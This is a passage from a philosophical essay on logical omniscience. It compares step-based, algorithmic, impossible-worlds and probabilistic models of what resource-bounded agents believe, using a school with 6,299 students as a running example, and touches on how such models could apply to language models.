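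Suppose an agent has room for only three sentences, and they are A, B and A → (B → C). C follows from these in two steps, but whether the agent can derive it can depend on which sentence it overwrites. If it derives B → C and stores the result in place of A, which it no longer needs, it can derive C in one more step. If it overwrites B instead, it can't finish the proof unless another agent that still has B sends B to it.

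An agent's limits can also affect what others may infer from its silence. Solaki's *The Effort of Reasoning* (2022) treats inferences as using up limited resources and applies this idea to a puzzle about children with muddy foreheads. Each child sees every forehead but her own. Their father says that at least one of them is muddy, then asks repeatedly whether anyone knows that she is muddy. Suppose two children are muddy. Each of them sees one muddy forehead and reasons that, if her own were clean, the other muddy child would have said yes the first time. When the other stays silent, she concludes that she is muddy too. This works only if she can assume that the other child had the resources to draw the easier conclusion.

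In *Getting the Picture*, the economists Akerlof, Holden and Li (2026) instead limit how many pieces of information a person can think about and connect at once. They use this limit to explain how someone deciding whether to refinance a mortgage can have all the relevant facts and still not see what follows. By this measure, a long proof that never combines more than two facts could be easier than a single inference that needs eight. This measure fits Schwarz's observation about ordinary people better than a count of steps does.

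### Is a shorter proof easier?

The example of the school comes from Soysal (2024). *An Algorithmic Impossible-Worlds Model of Belief and Knowledge* criticises step-based models on two grounds, one of which is that they date some beliefs too late. Soysal's student Ola can add 2 to any number but has never thought about 19,822. When asked for 19,822 + 2, she immediately gives the right answer. On Bjerring and Skipper's account, she comes to believe the answer when she works it out. Soysal holds that she believed it all along, because believing something means being ready to act on it, and Ola was ready before she was asked.

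We think this disagreement is largely about the word "belief". Bjerring and Skipper agree that Ola had the ability. They could count her as believing whatever she can reach in, say, one step, by using ⟨1⟩B where they now use B. This would not bring back logical omniscience. In the chain from p₁ to p₄, the agent would count as believing p₂ but not p₃, because p₃ takes two steps from its stored beliefs. Soysal likewise accepts that a series of easy inferences may not be easy as a whole.

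However, this reply works only if the number of steps is a good guide to what an agent can readily do, and Soysal also argues that it isn't. A conclusion with a very long derivation may be easy for an agent who remembers it or has learned it from someone else. Many people believe Fermat's Last Theorem because they have heard that it was proved, without having followed any of the proof.

Step-based models can account for these cases, at least partly. A remembered theorem can be one of the agent's initial beliefs, and testimony can enter as an observation, as when the agent read the number of students in a report. Proof length is irrelevant to these beliefs because the agent did not get them by proving them. But the models treat every stored sentence as equally available. They cannot represent Elga and Rayo's crossword solver, who knows the word "dreamt" but cannot think of it, unless remembering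 also counts as a step that uses some of the agent's limited resources.

Models that count reasoning steps have more difficulty with facts that people recognize without proof. Someone who looks at two rows of three coins can see that they also form three columns of two, and so that 2 × 3 = 3 × 2. Deriving this from the axioms of arithmetic requires many more steps than this person takes. Bjerring and Skipper leave the set of rules R open, partly because an experienced logician can see at once what a beginner has to work out. We could therefore add a rule that covers the coins in one step. But if we add a rule whenever an agent finds something easy, the number of steps only restates what we already knew the agent finds easy. It explains the agent's performance only if we have independent evidence for the rules, such as how long people take to make different inferences.

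A short proof can also be hard to find. Suppose another school has 6,319 students. One multiplication, 71 × 89 = 6,319, proves that the number is not prime. But someone who tests primes in order needs 20 divisions to discover that 71 divides 6,319, almost as many as the 22 needed to prove that 6,299 is prime. Similarly, in logic, if an agent can choose among 20 inferences at every step, a particular five-step proof is one of 3.2 million possible sequences.

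This seems to us the most serious problem for Bjerring and Skipper, because ⟨n⟩Bφ requires only that some sequence of n steps leads to φ. The agent might not find that sequence, even if it has time for n steps. Soysal points out that an agent who believes "it is raining" and "if it is raining, the streets are wet" may try other inferences first, or never think of modus ponens. Bjerring and Skipper also have an operator for what holds after every sequence of n steps. But one such sequence adds nothing to the agent's beliefs, so the agent believes φ after all of them only if it already believed φ.

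Step logic avoids the problem of search by having the agent draw every conclusion it can at each step, which is why the number of beliefs grew so fast in the example with conjunctions. Soysal suggests that Solaki and colleagues could avoid the problem for single inferences if the rules "available" to an agent are those it would quickly apply when prompted. For longer proofs, we would still need to know how the agent chooses its next step.

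### Steps in an agent without inference rules

All these models assume that reasoning consists of applying rules to sentences. A neural network passes numbers through layers, and modus ponens is not part of that description. Soysal notes that every algorithm plausibly corresponds to some formal system, so we might always be able to find rules that match what a program does, but they would look nothing like the standard rules. If modus ponens is not one of the network's steps, we cannot assume that a network that believes φ and φ → ψ is one step away from believing ψ.

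It is unclear what else to count in a language model. A layer changes the activations, but this need not amount to drawing a conclusion. A forward pass yields only one token, which is rarely enough to state a conclusion. A line of written reasoning is a better candidate because it can state a conclusion that the model can use in later lines. A model that writes out the 22 divisions for 6,299 is quite similar to an agent in step logic. However, the model may do the work of several inferences before it writes a line, or write a line that doesn't affect its answer. The number of lines is therefore only a rough measure of the reasoning.

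Measuring the resources a model uses may be easier than counting its reasoning steps. We can count the tokens it generates before it answers, even if we can't divide the text into inferences. This would give us a budget like the one in Solaki and colleagues' example, but we would have no list of inference rules and how much of the budget each one uses, from which to predict what the model can derive.

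A model of belief can also leave the reasoning mechanism unspecified. Kaplan and Schubert (2000) model the growth of an agent's beliefs as a finite computation, and their logic allows any mechanism that meets certain constraints. They show that we can then reason soundly about another agent's beliefs by running its mechanism ourselves. If a neural network met the constraints, we could reason about its beliefs by questioning a copy of it, without first deciding what counts as a reasoning step.

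## Belief as what an algorithm can compute in time

If we can find out what an agent believes by questioning it, we might define its beliefs by its answers. The computer scientist Rohit Parikh took this approach in 1987, writing that "real knowledge is not a set but a behaviour" (quoted in Soysal). Joseph Halpern, Yoram Moses and Moshe Vardi gave the idea its standard form in 1994 and called it algorithmic knowledge.

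### Answers instead of worlds

Their models add a procedure A to an ordinary possible-worlds model. A takes a sentence and returns "yes", "no" or "?". The clause for knowledge does not mention worlds:

The agent knows φ if and only if A(φ) = "yes".

Suppose the agent in the school example remembers the number of students and returns "?" to any question about primes. It knows that there are 6,299 students but not that this number is prime. The clause does not connect the two answers, so the agent is not logically omniscient.

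The clause alone would also let an agent "know" falsehoods. Knowledge therefore requires a sound procedure, which Halpern and Pucella define by two conditions:

- If A(φ) = "yes", φ is true at every accessible world.
- If A(φ) = "no", φ is false at one or more accessible worlds.

A "no" from a sound procedure means only that the agent does not know φ. Zoe can't tell whether there is a dog in the yard, so she could answer "no" to both "there is a dog" and "there is no dog". Without the soundness requirement, the clause defines belief.

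Soundness does not make an agent competent, since a procedure that always returns "?" is sound. The definition also sets no time limit. Soysal imagines a baseball outfielder who would need three hours to calculate where a ball will land. The definition implies that this player already knows where it will land, but the player does not.

### Knowledge with a time limit

Ho Ngoc Duc's 2001 doctoral thesis added the missing time limit. Kⁿφ means that the agent, if asked about φ, can reliably derive the answer "yes" within n units of time, and K^∃φ means that it can do so in some finite time. "Reliably" implies that the answer is correct and that the agent has a fixed way of choosing a suitable method, so a lucky choice doesn't count.

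Duc's agents can always fall back on a general program for proving theorems. They will therefore eventually prove every theorem of their system, and if K^∃φ and K^∃(φ → ψ) hold, so does K^∃ψ. Such an agent is logically omniscient when given enough time, but not when limited to n units of time.

Artemov and Kuznets (2013), in *Logical omniscience as infeasibility*, credit Duc with making the problem quantitative but consider the project unfinished. Duc's principles refer to functions that give the time needed for various kinds of problem, without specifying those functions. Artemov and Kuznets also take Kⁿφ to mean that n steps are enough if the agent chooses the right strategy. This interpretation would bring back the search problem of step-based models. On the definition Soysal quotes, however, the agent's procedure chooses the strategy, and the time spent choosing counts towards n.

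### What complexity theory adds

Artemov and Kuznets compare chess with tic-tac-toe. Anyone who knows the rules of either game has all the information needed to work out how to avoid losing, where that is possible. The standard semantics therefore treats the games alike. But people can learn to play tic-tac-toe perfectly, and nobody can do this for chess because it takes too much work.

Complexity theory usually counts a method as feasible if its running time grows at most polynomially with the size n of the problem, as n² does, rather than exponentially, as 2ⁿ does. Artemov and Kuznets (2009), in *Logical Omniscience as a Computational Complexity Problem*, use this standard to test logics of knowledge. The weaker test requires that whenever "F is known" is valid in the logic, F has a proof whose length is at most polynomial in the length of "F is known". The stronger test requires an algorithm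 that finds a proof of each such F in polynomial time. A logic that fails the test counts as logically omniscient, because it attributes knowledge that no agent could feasibly prove.

To see how the standard logics do on these tests, we need three classes of yes-or-no problems:

- P contains the problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time.
- NP contains those where a "yes" has evidence that one can check in polynomial time. For example, to show that some propositional sentences can all be true together, it is enough to give one assignment of truth values that makes them true.
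- coNP contains those where a "no" has such evidence. Whether some premises entail a conclusion is a problem of this kind, because one assignment with true premises and a false conclusion settles that they do not.

Checking propositional consequence is coNP-complete, so it is at least as hard as every other problem in coNP. A polynomial-time method for it would prove that P = NP.

In most standard logics of knowledge, "F is known" is valid exactly when F is valid, and it is only one symbol longer than F. If such a logic passed the stronger test, we could find a proof of any valid F in time polynomial in the length of F. Artemov and Kuznets conclude that these logics fail the stronger test unless P = NP, and the weaker test unless NP = coNP.

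The claim that limited agents cannot feasibly check all consequences rests on the conjecture that P and NP differ, which nobody has proved. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, the blog of computer scientists Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch, calls P versus NP the biggest open problem in mathematics.

A stronger conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, has turned out to be false. It concerned 3-SAT, the problem of whether a list of conditions, each of the form "this or this or this", can all hold together. Under the hypothesis, there is some c > 0 for which every 3-SAT algorithm needs time 2^(cn) for n variables. In October 2026 OpenAI refuted it with an algorithm whose running time, according to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), is 2^O(n log log n / √(log n)) up to a polynomial factor. This grows more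 slowly than 2^(cn) for every positive c. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) also refutes the hypothesis.

The refutation affects arguments about omniscience because premises entail a conclusion exactly when the premises and the negated conclusion cannot all be true. One can rewrite any propositional sentence as a 3-SAT problem by adding about one variable for each connective. Checking whether a conclusion follows therefore takes less than exponential time in the length of the sentences, and arguments about limited reasoners cannot assume otherwise.

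This makes no difference to what any actual agent can compute. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that OpenAI's algorithm tries every assignment on inputs with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. No computer could store a larger input.

These results describe how the difficulty of the hardest cases grows with their size, so they don't show whether a particular agent will miss a particular consequence. Testing whether a number is prime isn't hard by this standard, since Agrawal, Kayal and Saxena found a polynomial-time algorithm for it in 2002, but the agent in the school example still doesn't know whether 6,299 is prime.

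Artemov and Kuznets recommend justification logic, which replaces "F is known" with "t is a justification for F". They show that such logics pass both tests. The term t encodes the steps of a proof, so a claim to know something difficult is long. For example, "The agent knows that 6,299 is prime" would become a longer statement that includes a record of the 22 divisions. This record shows how much work the knowledge requires, but to decide whether an agent has the knowledge, we also need to know how much work the agent can do in the time available.

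### Soysal's model

Soysal combines a time limit with impossible worlds. For belief, the model has the following parts:

- a set of worlds, some of them possible. For every incomplete or inconsistent set of sentences, there is an impossible world where exactly those sentences are true;
- a local algorithm A_w for each world w, which represents how the agent would answer questions at w. It returns "yes", "no" or "?";
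- a computation bound ε, the longest that an answer may take and still count as belief.

The local algorithm includes how the agent chooses a method. For example, Soysal's student Ola might use trial division to check whether 55,579 is prime but immediately answer "no" for a number ending in 4.

A world w′ is accessible from w if and only if it agrees with every answer that A_w gives within the bound. That is, for every sentence φ:

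- if A_w answers "yes" to φ within ε, then φ is true at w′;
- if A_w answers "no" to φ within ε, then φ is not true at w′.

A "?" or a late answer places no condition on w′. Belief keeps its usual clause, so the agent believes whatever is true at every accessible world. Soysal proves that, at any possible world w,

Bφ is true if and only if A_w answers "yes" to φ within ε.

One direction follows directly from the definition. If the algorithm outputs "yes" for φ in time, φ is true at every accessible world, so the agent believes φ.

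For the other direction, let Y be the set of all sentences that get a "yes" in time. Some sentences are too long to read within ε, so Y is incomplete, and there is an impossible world y where exactly the sentences in Y are true. This world is accessible because every sentence that gets a "yes" in time is true there, and no sentence that gets a "no" in time is, since the algorithm gives each sentence only one answer. If the agent believes φ, then φ is true at y, so φ is in Y and gets a "yes" in time.

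Knowledge also requires the answer to be correct. Soysal defines a second accessibility relation that ignores the agent's wrong answers, so whatever the agent knows is true.

### The school under two bounds

Suppose the agent recalls the number of students in one second and needs five seconds for each of the 22 divisions. The table shows what it believes under a five-second bound and under a three-minute bound.

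| Sentence | Time until the agent says "yes" | Bound of 5 seconds | Bound of 3 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The school has 6,299 students | 1 second | Believes it | Believes it |
| 6,298 is not prime | 2 seconds (it is even) | Believes it | Believes it |
| 6,299 is prime | 110 seconds | No belief | Believes it |
| The number of students is prime | 111 seconds | No belief | Believes it |

Under the short bound, there are accessible worlds with 6,299 students in which "6,299 is prime" is not among the truths. The long bound excludes these worlds. An agent with no method for testing primes would lack the last two beliefs under either bound, unless it remembered the answer or had been told it. An agent that hastily says 6,299 is a multiple of 7 has a false belief.

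### Competence without collapse

So far the local algorithm may be as incompetent as we like. Soysal suggests constraints for a competent agent, four of which concern the answers it would give eventually, however long it took:

- If it says "yes" to φ and to ψ, it says "yes" to φ ∧ ψ.
- If it says "yes" to φ ∧ ψ, it says "yes" to φ and to ψ.
- It says "yes" to ¬φ exactly when it says "no" to φ.
- It says "no" to ¬φ exactly when it says "yes" to φ.

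Two further constraints concern time. If the agent says "yes" to φ within i units of time and to ψ within j, it says "yes" to φ ∧ ψ within i + j + k units, where k is small. If it says "yes" to φ ∧ ψ within i units, it also says "yes" to φ and to ψ within i units each.

In the collapse argument, the conclusion of each step must be a belief so that it can serve as a premise for the next. The first four constraints guarantee only an eventual answer, which may come too late to count as belief. The rule for i + j + k adds up the times. With a bound of five seconds, an agent that takes two seconds over φ and two over ψ believes both. If k is also two seconds, the agent may need six seconds for φ ∧ ψ, and so may not believe it. Soysal argues more generally that a conclusion can be easy to reach from certain premises but not from the question alone, because the agent then has to retrieve the premises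 and may fail to.

The last constraint does close belief under one rule, because it requires anyone who believes a conjunction to believe each half. Applying the rule repeatedly yields only parts of sentences the agent already believes, so it does not lead to omniscience. Soysal doubts that the constraint always holds for people. Someone might agree that "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement" more readily than that she is a bank teller, because the combination seems more typical of her.

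The constraints on eventual answers also limit what an agent can believe now. If it believes φ, it says "no" to ¬φ, so it does not believe ¬φ as well. They even exclude the subtly inconsistent set {A, B, A → (B → C), ¬C} from the discussion of Bjerring's theorem. Soysal's language has only "not" and "and", so A → (B → C) is short for ¬(A ∧ ¬¬(B ∧ ¬C)). An agent that believed all four sentences would have to answer as follows:

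1. It says "yes" to B and to ¬C, so it says "yes" to B ∧ ¬C.
2. It therefore says "no" to ¬(B ∧ ¬C), and "yes" to ¬¬(B ∧ ¬C).
3. It says "yes" to A, so it says "yes" to A ∧ ¬¬(B ∧ ¬C).
4. It therefore says "no" to the negation of that sentence, which is A → (B → C).

But it was supposed to answer "yes" to A → (B → C), and it cannot give both answers. So the four constraints are too strong for an agent whose beliefs contain this hidden contradiction.

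In another respect, the four constraints are too weak. Let s be "the school has 6,299 students" and q be "the number of students is prime". The constraints allow an agent to believe s, s → q and s → ¬q, as long as it never gives a definite answer about q. They also allow it to believe s and s → q but answer "?" to q forever. Soysal notes that one can add similar constraints for other connectives, and a rule for "if" would deal with both cases. But if the added rules are complete for propositional logic, the agent, like Duc's agents, is omniscient about what it would eventually accept. Soysal accepts this because an agent may not yet believe what it would eventually accept.

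No real agent could always satisfy the first constraint, because repeatedly joining a sentence to itself with "and" eventually produces a conjunction too long for the agent to read in its lifetime. At best, the constraints describe real agents for sentences up to a certain length.

### Who sets the bound?

Soysal puts the bound at a few seconds, since we would not say that Ola believes 38,629 is prime if she had to think for three weeks first. The exact bound depends on the context in which someone attributes the belief. Here Soysal follows Stalnaker, who thought no natural line separates easily accessible information from the rest and did not consider this a serious problem. In a timed quiz, for instance, only an immediate answer might count as knowledge.

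A time limit in seconds seems reasonable for people, whose thinking speeds do not differ enormously. It works poorly for programs, because the same program would gain beliefs when moved to a faster computer. We could instead limit the number of steps the program takes, or the amount of text a language model generates before answering. Either way, we have not fully specified what it means to say that a program believes something until we state the limit. Two researchers who use different limits can disagree about whether a program believes something even if they agree on all the facts.

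The model also implies that raising the bound can add beliefs but never remove them. An agent might say within two seconds that 6,299 is not prime, but say that it is prime if given two minutes to check. A local algorithm gives one answer to each sentence, so it can't represent both responses. We would have to assign the agent different algorithms in the two situations, or include the time allowed in the question. The same problem arises with language models, which may change their answers when they can write out reasoning first.

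### Recognising an answer and finding it

Defining belief by answers to yes-or-no questions has another unwelcome result, because the question can contain information that the agent could not easily have found. In the earlier example of the school with 6,319 students, someone who tests primes in order needs 20 divisions to find the factor 71. But if we ask the same person whether 71 divides 6,319, they need only one division to answer "yes". With a bound of five seconds, the model implies that this person already believes that 71 divides 6,319 but does not believe that 6,319 has a factor other than 1 and itself.

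The problem is worse in computer security. An attacker who cannot factor a large number could still quickly confirm either factor when asked about it, and would count as knowing both, but cannot use this supposed knowledge to break a code. A timely "yes" is not enough here, because knowledge was supposed to be a capacity to act. Elga and Rayo's access tables handle the case better, since they can put "does 71 divide 6,319?" and "what are the factors of 6,319?" in different rows.

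### Do the worlds add anything?

Soysal gives three reasons to keep the worlds, which concern content, action and learning. Without these reasons, we could apparently leave the worlds out, since the agent believes φ exactly when the algorithm outputs "yes" in time.

With impossible worlds, the objects of belief can be sets of worlds instead of sentences. However, if the impossible worlds are unrestricted, no two sentences have the same content, so these sets distinguish beliefs as finely as sentences do. Soysal concedes that this is a disadvantage of impossible worlds, and has also developed similar algorithmic models that use only possible worlds.

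The second reason is that people act on beliefs they cannot put into words. An experienced outfielder runs to the right spot without being able to say where the ball will land. Soysal therefore lets "yes" stand for any behaviour that would tend to satisfy the agent's desires if φ and its other beliefs were true. If this definition used only possible worlds, beliefs would again be closed under entailment. When φ entails ψ, the possible worlds where φ is true are exactly those where φ and ψ are both true, so acting on φ is already acting on ψ. This no longer follows once the definition includes impossible worlds where φ is true and ψ is not.

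But if a world is only a list of sentences, it is unclear what would satisfy anyone's desires there. Suppose a teacher wants to divide 6,299 students into equal groups. In an impossible world where 6,299 is not prime, nothing determines which attempt would succeed unless the list includes a group size.

Learning provides the best reason. Halpern and Pucella mention a simpler way to combine algorithms with impossible worlds, in which the agent has access to a single world where the true sentences are exactly those for which the algorithm answers "yes". Soysal objects that learning would then rule nothing out. In Soysal's model, once the agent has done the 22 divisions and can recall the result immediately, it loses access to every world where "6,299 is prime" is not true. This preserves the principle that gaining information means eliminating worlds, which Bjerring thought a model of limited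 reasoners must give up.

To preserve it, the model has to make some strange worlds accessible. Before the agent has done the divisions, it has no timely answer to m ("6,299 is prime") or to ¬m. It therefore rules out neither, so we can add both to the set Y from the proof and get an accessible world where both are true. The same construction shows that if each sentence in a set is true at some accessible world, all of them are true at a single accessible world.

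Soysal grants that this may seem counterintuitive but points out that the agent can still reject the sentence m ∧ ¬m, which need not be true at a world where m and ¬m are both true. A richer language could also include a way to say that m and ¬m both obtain, and the algorithm could answer "no" to that. Without this addition, one cannot tell from the accessible worlds which open possibilities the agent considers compatible with each other.

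Two lists determine which worlds are accessible: the sentences to which the algorithm answers "yes" in time and those to which it answers "no" in time. A sentence is true at some accessible world exactly when it is not on the second list. Jago challenged critics of worlds to explain how a list of beliefs is related to a list of what the agent regards as possible. Here the algorithm produces both lists, and any competence constraints we adopt relate them. The worlds help us describe learning, but the algorithm and the time bound determine what the agent believes.

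## Where the models are equivalent and where probability separates them

We can also replace parts of these models other than the worlds without changing what the agent believes. Halpern and Pucella give a theorem, which they credit to Wansing and to Ronald Fagin and colleagues, that four different kinds of model can each represent any finite set of beliefs. The four stop being equivalent only under further conditions, the most important of which is that beliefs come in degrees.

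### One list of beliefs, four models

The theorem covers models that use awareness sets, algorithms or impossible worlds, and also syntactic models, which simply list the agent's beliefs at each world. Let F be any finite set of sentences, and let G be any consistent set of sentences that do not mention belief. Then there is a model of each kind with a possible world w where everything in G is true and the agent believes exactly the sentences in F. The constructions take one line each:

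| Kind of model | Worlds the agent can access from w | Why the agent believes exactly F |
|---|---|---|
| Syntactic | None | The list of beliefs at w is F |
| Awareness | None | The awareness set at w is F |
| Algorithmic | None | The procedure answers "yes" to the sentences in F and to no others |
| Impossible worlds | One impossible world | The sentences in F are the only ones true there |

F and G can be unrelated. G can describe a school with 6,299 students while F contains "the school has 12 students" and "the school does not have 12 students". The result also holds for infinite sets of beliefs, except in algorithmic models when no program can decide which sentences are in F. For example, no algorithmic model has an agent who believes all the truths of arithmetic and nothing else.

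Suppose researchers ask a system 1,000 yes-or-no questions and record which sentences it accepts. They can build a model of each of the four kinds that matches the record perfectly. The match is not evidence for one kind of model over another, or that the system has beliefs at all, because the same constructions would fit 1,000 answers chosen by tossing a coin. The match also doesn't help predict the next answer, because for every model in which the system accepts the next sentence, another model of the same kind fits the record equally well but has the system not accepting it.

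A model can make predictions only if researchers decide beforehand which awareness sets, algorithms or worlds to allow. Suppose an agent does not accept "the number of students is prime". If its awareness set is a vocabulary, teaching it the word "prime" should be enough to change its answer. If it has a fixed procedure and a time limit, more time should help, but teaching it the word should not. The predictions differ because of these added restrictions.

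### Where the restrictions could come from

Halpern and Pucella suggest choosing a model by the reason for the agent's ignorance. They would model an agent that lacks a concept with a limited vocabulary, and one that lacks computing power with an algorithm, provided that we know roughly which algorithm it uses. In their example, Alice wonders whether an eavesdropper, Eve, has decrypted a message. If Alice has no idea what algorithm Eve is using, an awareness model may serve her better, with Eve aware of the message in some worlds and not in others. This model leaves out Eve's computation, even though her obstacle is still computational.

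Halpern and Pucella prefer impossible worlds for modeling someone who does not know whether a number is prime, because such a person regards both answers as possible. If the number is in fact prime, an awareness model can represent the person as not believing that it is prime. But the model has no world where the number is composite, so it cannot represent that the person considers this possible.

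They also point out that few people have asked how to choose the impossible worlds, and sketch a method. We first describe the worlds without checking that they are possible, then apply a simple test that removes the clearly impossible ones. The test might show that 3 is prime but not that 2^24,036,583 − 1 is.

Suppose an agent wonders which of 6,298, 6,299 and 6,319 are prime. The loose description allows all eight combinations of answers. If the test is to divide each number by 2, 3, 5 and 7, it removes only the four combinations in which 6,298 is prime, so the agent believes that 6,298 is not prime and has no belief about the other two. If the test covers all 22 primes up to 79, only the correct combination remains, because 71 divides 6,319 and none of the 22 divides 6,299. Someone who fixed either test in advance could be wrong about the agent, which might know that 6,319 is composite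 but be unsure about 6,298.

The agent is still logically omniscient about sentences built from these three claims, because the ordinary truth tables fix the truth value of every compound sentence in each combination. An agent whose awareness set is defined by a vocabulary has the same limitation.

### When a possible world must be accessible

The table of constructions relies on agents that can access no possible world. Requiring at least one accessible possible world does not affect syntactic and algorithmic models, because their clauses for belief do not mention worlds. In awareness models the agent's beliefs must be consistent, as before, and with this requirement they must also be consistent in impossible-worlds models. This rules out the earlier model of an agent that takes 6,299 to be a multiple of 7, which worked only because the agent could not access the model's one possible world.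 If the required world may be either possible or impossible, the requirement does not restrict an agent's beliefs in an impossible-worlds model.

Awareness models and impossible-worlds models also begin to differ at this point, over beliefs about one's own beliefs. Halpern and Pucella assume that the same worlds are accessible from everywhere. Suppose an agent believes that it believes φ. In an impossible-worlds model, "the agent believes φ" is then true at an accessible possible world, so φ is true at every accessible world and the agent does believe φ. In an awareness model the agent can be mistaken, because φ may be in its awareness set at the accessible world but not at the actual one. To allow for false reports of one's own beliefs, an impossible-worlds model would have to drop one of the assumptions that rule them out.

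### Weights on impossible worlds

A probabilistic model needs at least one accessible world, because it spreads a total weight of 1 over the worlds the agent can access. The agent's credence in a sentence is the total weight of the worlds where the sentence is true. If all accessible worlds are possible, a sentence never has lower credence than one that entails it, and every logical truth has credence 1. Skipper and Bjerring, in *Bayesianism for non-ideal agents*, identify these two results as the main sources of omniscience in probability theory.

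Let m be "6,299 is prime". Suppose a friend who is usually right about such things has told the agent that m is true. The agent puts a weight of 0.7 on a possible world, where m is true and ¬m is not, and 0.3 on an impossible world. Its credences depend on what is true at the impossible world:

| True at the impossible world | Credence in m | Credence in ¬m | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| ¬m but not m | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
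| Both m and ¬m | 1.0 | 0.3 | 1.3 |
| Neither | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 |

The weights add up to 1 in every row, and the only oddity is that the truth values of sentences need not follow the rules of logic. Halpern and Pucella prove that the only general constraint left on credences is that they lie between 0 and 1. So the credences of a sentence and its negation need not sum to 1, although some methods for training probes assume that they do.

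An awareness model cannot produce any of these rows. All its worlds are possible, so m has a probability of 1 whatever the awareness set contains, and logically equivalent sentences always have the same probability. The agent may fail to believe explicitly that two equivalent sentences are equally probable, but it can never believe that their probabilities differ. If we changed the model so that an agent had credences only in sentences it was aware of, the agent would have no credence in m until someone mentioned it, and would then be certain of it.

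So degrees of belief do separate the two approaches, and they favour impossible worlds. However, the problem of fitting anything at all comes back with them. Elliott (2017), in *Impossible worlds and partial belief*, shows how to choose weights that yield any credences we like over a countable set of sentences. Suppose someone has these three:

- 0.6 in "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement"
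- 0.4 in "Linda is a bank teller"
- 0.3 in "Linda is not a bank teller"

We put weight 0.3 on a world where all three sentences are true, 0.1 on one where only the first two are, 0.2 on one where only the first is, and 0.4 on one where nothing is true. Adding the weights of the worlds where each sentence is true gives the three credences, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3. The same method works for any other credences. Requiring every world to contain each sentence or its negation restricts it slightly, because the credences in a sentence and its negation must then sum to at least 1.

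Elliott's main objection is that unrestricted impossible worlds give the agent credences in things that no sentence expresses. When probability theory assigns a number to a set of worlds, it normally also assigns one to the set's complement (all the other worlds), and to the overlap of any two sets that have numbers. The set of worlds where m is true corresponds to the sentence m, but if the impossible worlds are unrestricted, its complement corresponds to no sentence. It doesn't correspond to ¬m, because m and ¬m are both true at some worlds and neither is true at others. Elliott shows that there are at least as many such cases as there are sentences with credences. We could require a sentence for every complement and every overlap, but given a weak assumption about which worlds exist, those sentences must be logically equivalent to ordinary negations and conjunctions, which brings back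 much of the agent's logical perfection.

One way to answer the objection is to give credences only to sentences and treat the weights as a device for generating those credences. But then the weighted worlds contain no information beyond what is in a table of sentences and their credences.

### Credences that change with reasoning

Skipper and Bjerring extend their step-based model of belief to credences. When reasoning adds consequences to an accessible world, the world keeps its weight. The agent can come to have credence x in φ after n steps if the worlds from which φ follows within n steps have a total weight of x. Counting the steps avoids the collapse argument, as before.

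The first two rows of the table show how this works and how it fails. Suppose the impossible world contains ¬m and the axioms of arithmetic. The agent's credences are 0.7 in m and 0.3 in ¬m, which look sensible. If the agent works through a proof of m, the impossible world gains m as well. The agent's credence in m then rises to 1 while its credence in ¬m stays at 0.3, so the two sum to 1.3 instead of 1.

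Worlds only gain sentences in this process, so reasoning alone can never lower a credence in a sentence about the world. But a person who had just proved that 6,299 is prime would stop giving any credence to the claim that it isn't. To represent this, the model needs a further rule. For instance, the agent could discard any world that comes to contain both a sentence and its negation, and transfer its weight to the remaining worlds. Solaki and colleagues discard such worlds in their logic for belief, and here the rule would give a credence of 1 that 6,299 is prime and 0 that it isn't.

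In 1983, Daniel Garber proposed a way to model learning logic without impossible worlds. He restricts the agent to the sentences relevant to its current problem and adds new simple sentences of the form "A entails B", which the agent can be uncertain about. Ellery Eells replied that even a small language contains logical truths too complicated for anyone to recognise, and Garber's agents are certain of them all. The same objection applies to models that treat awareness as a vocabulary.

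### Can incoherent credences be rational?

An agent that has not done the 22 divisions may have good grounds for a particular credence in m. About one in nine whole numbers near 6,299 is prime. Primes of that size all end in 1, 3, 7 or 9, so about two in seven numbers with those endings are prime. An agent that has looked only at the last digit, and has had no help, could reasonably have a credence of about 0.29. Standard probability theory requires a credence of 1, for which this agent has no grounds.

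The best-known argument for coherence involves betting. Suppose an agent with a credence of 0.3 in a sentence will buy or sell, for 30p, a ticket that pays £1 if the sentence is true. A Dutch book is a set of such bets that each seem fair to the agent but together guarantee a loss. The agent with credences of 1.0 in m and 0.3 in ¬m will pay £1.30 for the two tickets. Exactly one ticket pays, so the agent loses 30p. The agent with credences of 0.7 and 0 will sell both tickets for a total of 70p and then pay out £1.

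The first agent's arithmetic is correct. It expects the tickets to pay £1 in total at the possible world and £2 at the impossible one, and 0.7 × £1 + 0.3 × £2 = £1.30. Its mistake is to give probability 0.3 to a world where both tickets pay, which anyone who understands the word "not" can rule out.

But the argument also implies that the agent with the reasonable credence is irrational. If the agent has a credence of 0.29 in m and 0.71 in ¬m, a bookmaker who knows that 6,299 is prime can buy a ticket on m for 29p and collect £1. Eells noted that a bookmaker needs to know only one logical fact that the agent doesn't. The argument seems to prove too much, since it implies that anyone who has not proved every theorem is irrational.

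Ian Hacking had suggested a remedy in 1967. For Hacking, a sentence is possible for a person if the person does not know that it is false, and credences have to respect only the entailments that the person recognises. The fair opponent is then a bookmaker who knows no more than the agent. This bookmaker does not know which side of m to bet on, so the credence of 0.29 is safe. The bookmaker can still exploit credences of 1.0 and 0.3 if both parties can see that one ticket must lose.

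Eells objected that Hacking's theory counts anyone who is unaware of an incoherence as rational, because the bookmaker must be unaware of it too. Skipper and Bjerring agree, and conclude that the theory forbids no incoherence, however obvious. The objection seems right if the bookmaker must be unaware of whatever the agent is unaware of. It is much weaker if the bookmaker shares only the agent's information and may think for a short, fixed time before betting. Such a bookmaker would soon notice that tickets on m and ¬m cannot both pay, but would not finish 22 divisions. The standard of rationality then depends on how long the bookmaker may think, just as Soysal's account of belief depends on a computation bound.

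In *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning*, MacFie (2017) uses probability and the theory of algorithms to define fair bets on unproved statements. MacFie also considers markets whose traders have limited computing resources, an idea that others have developed much further.

### Logical induction

Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, describe a reasoner that revises its credences every day while a slower process turns out proofs. They treat its credences as prices in a market with three components:

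- D_n is the finite list of sentences proved by day n. Nothing ever leaves the list.
- P_n(φ) is the price on day n of a share in φ, which is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing otherwise.
- A trader is a program that decides each day what to buy and sell in the light of the prices so far. An efficient trader does this in time polynomial in n.

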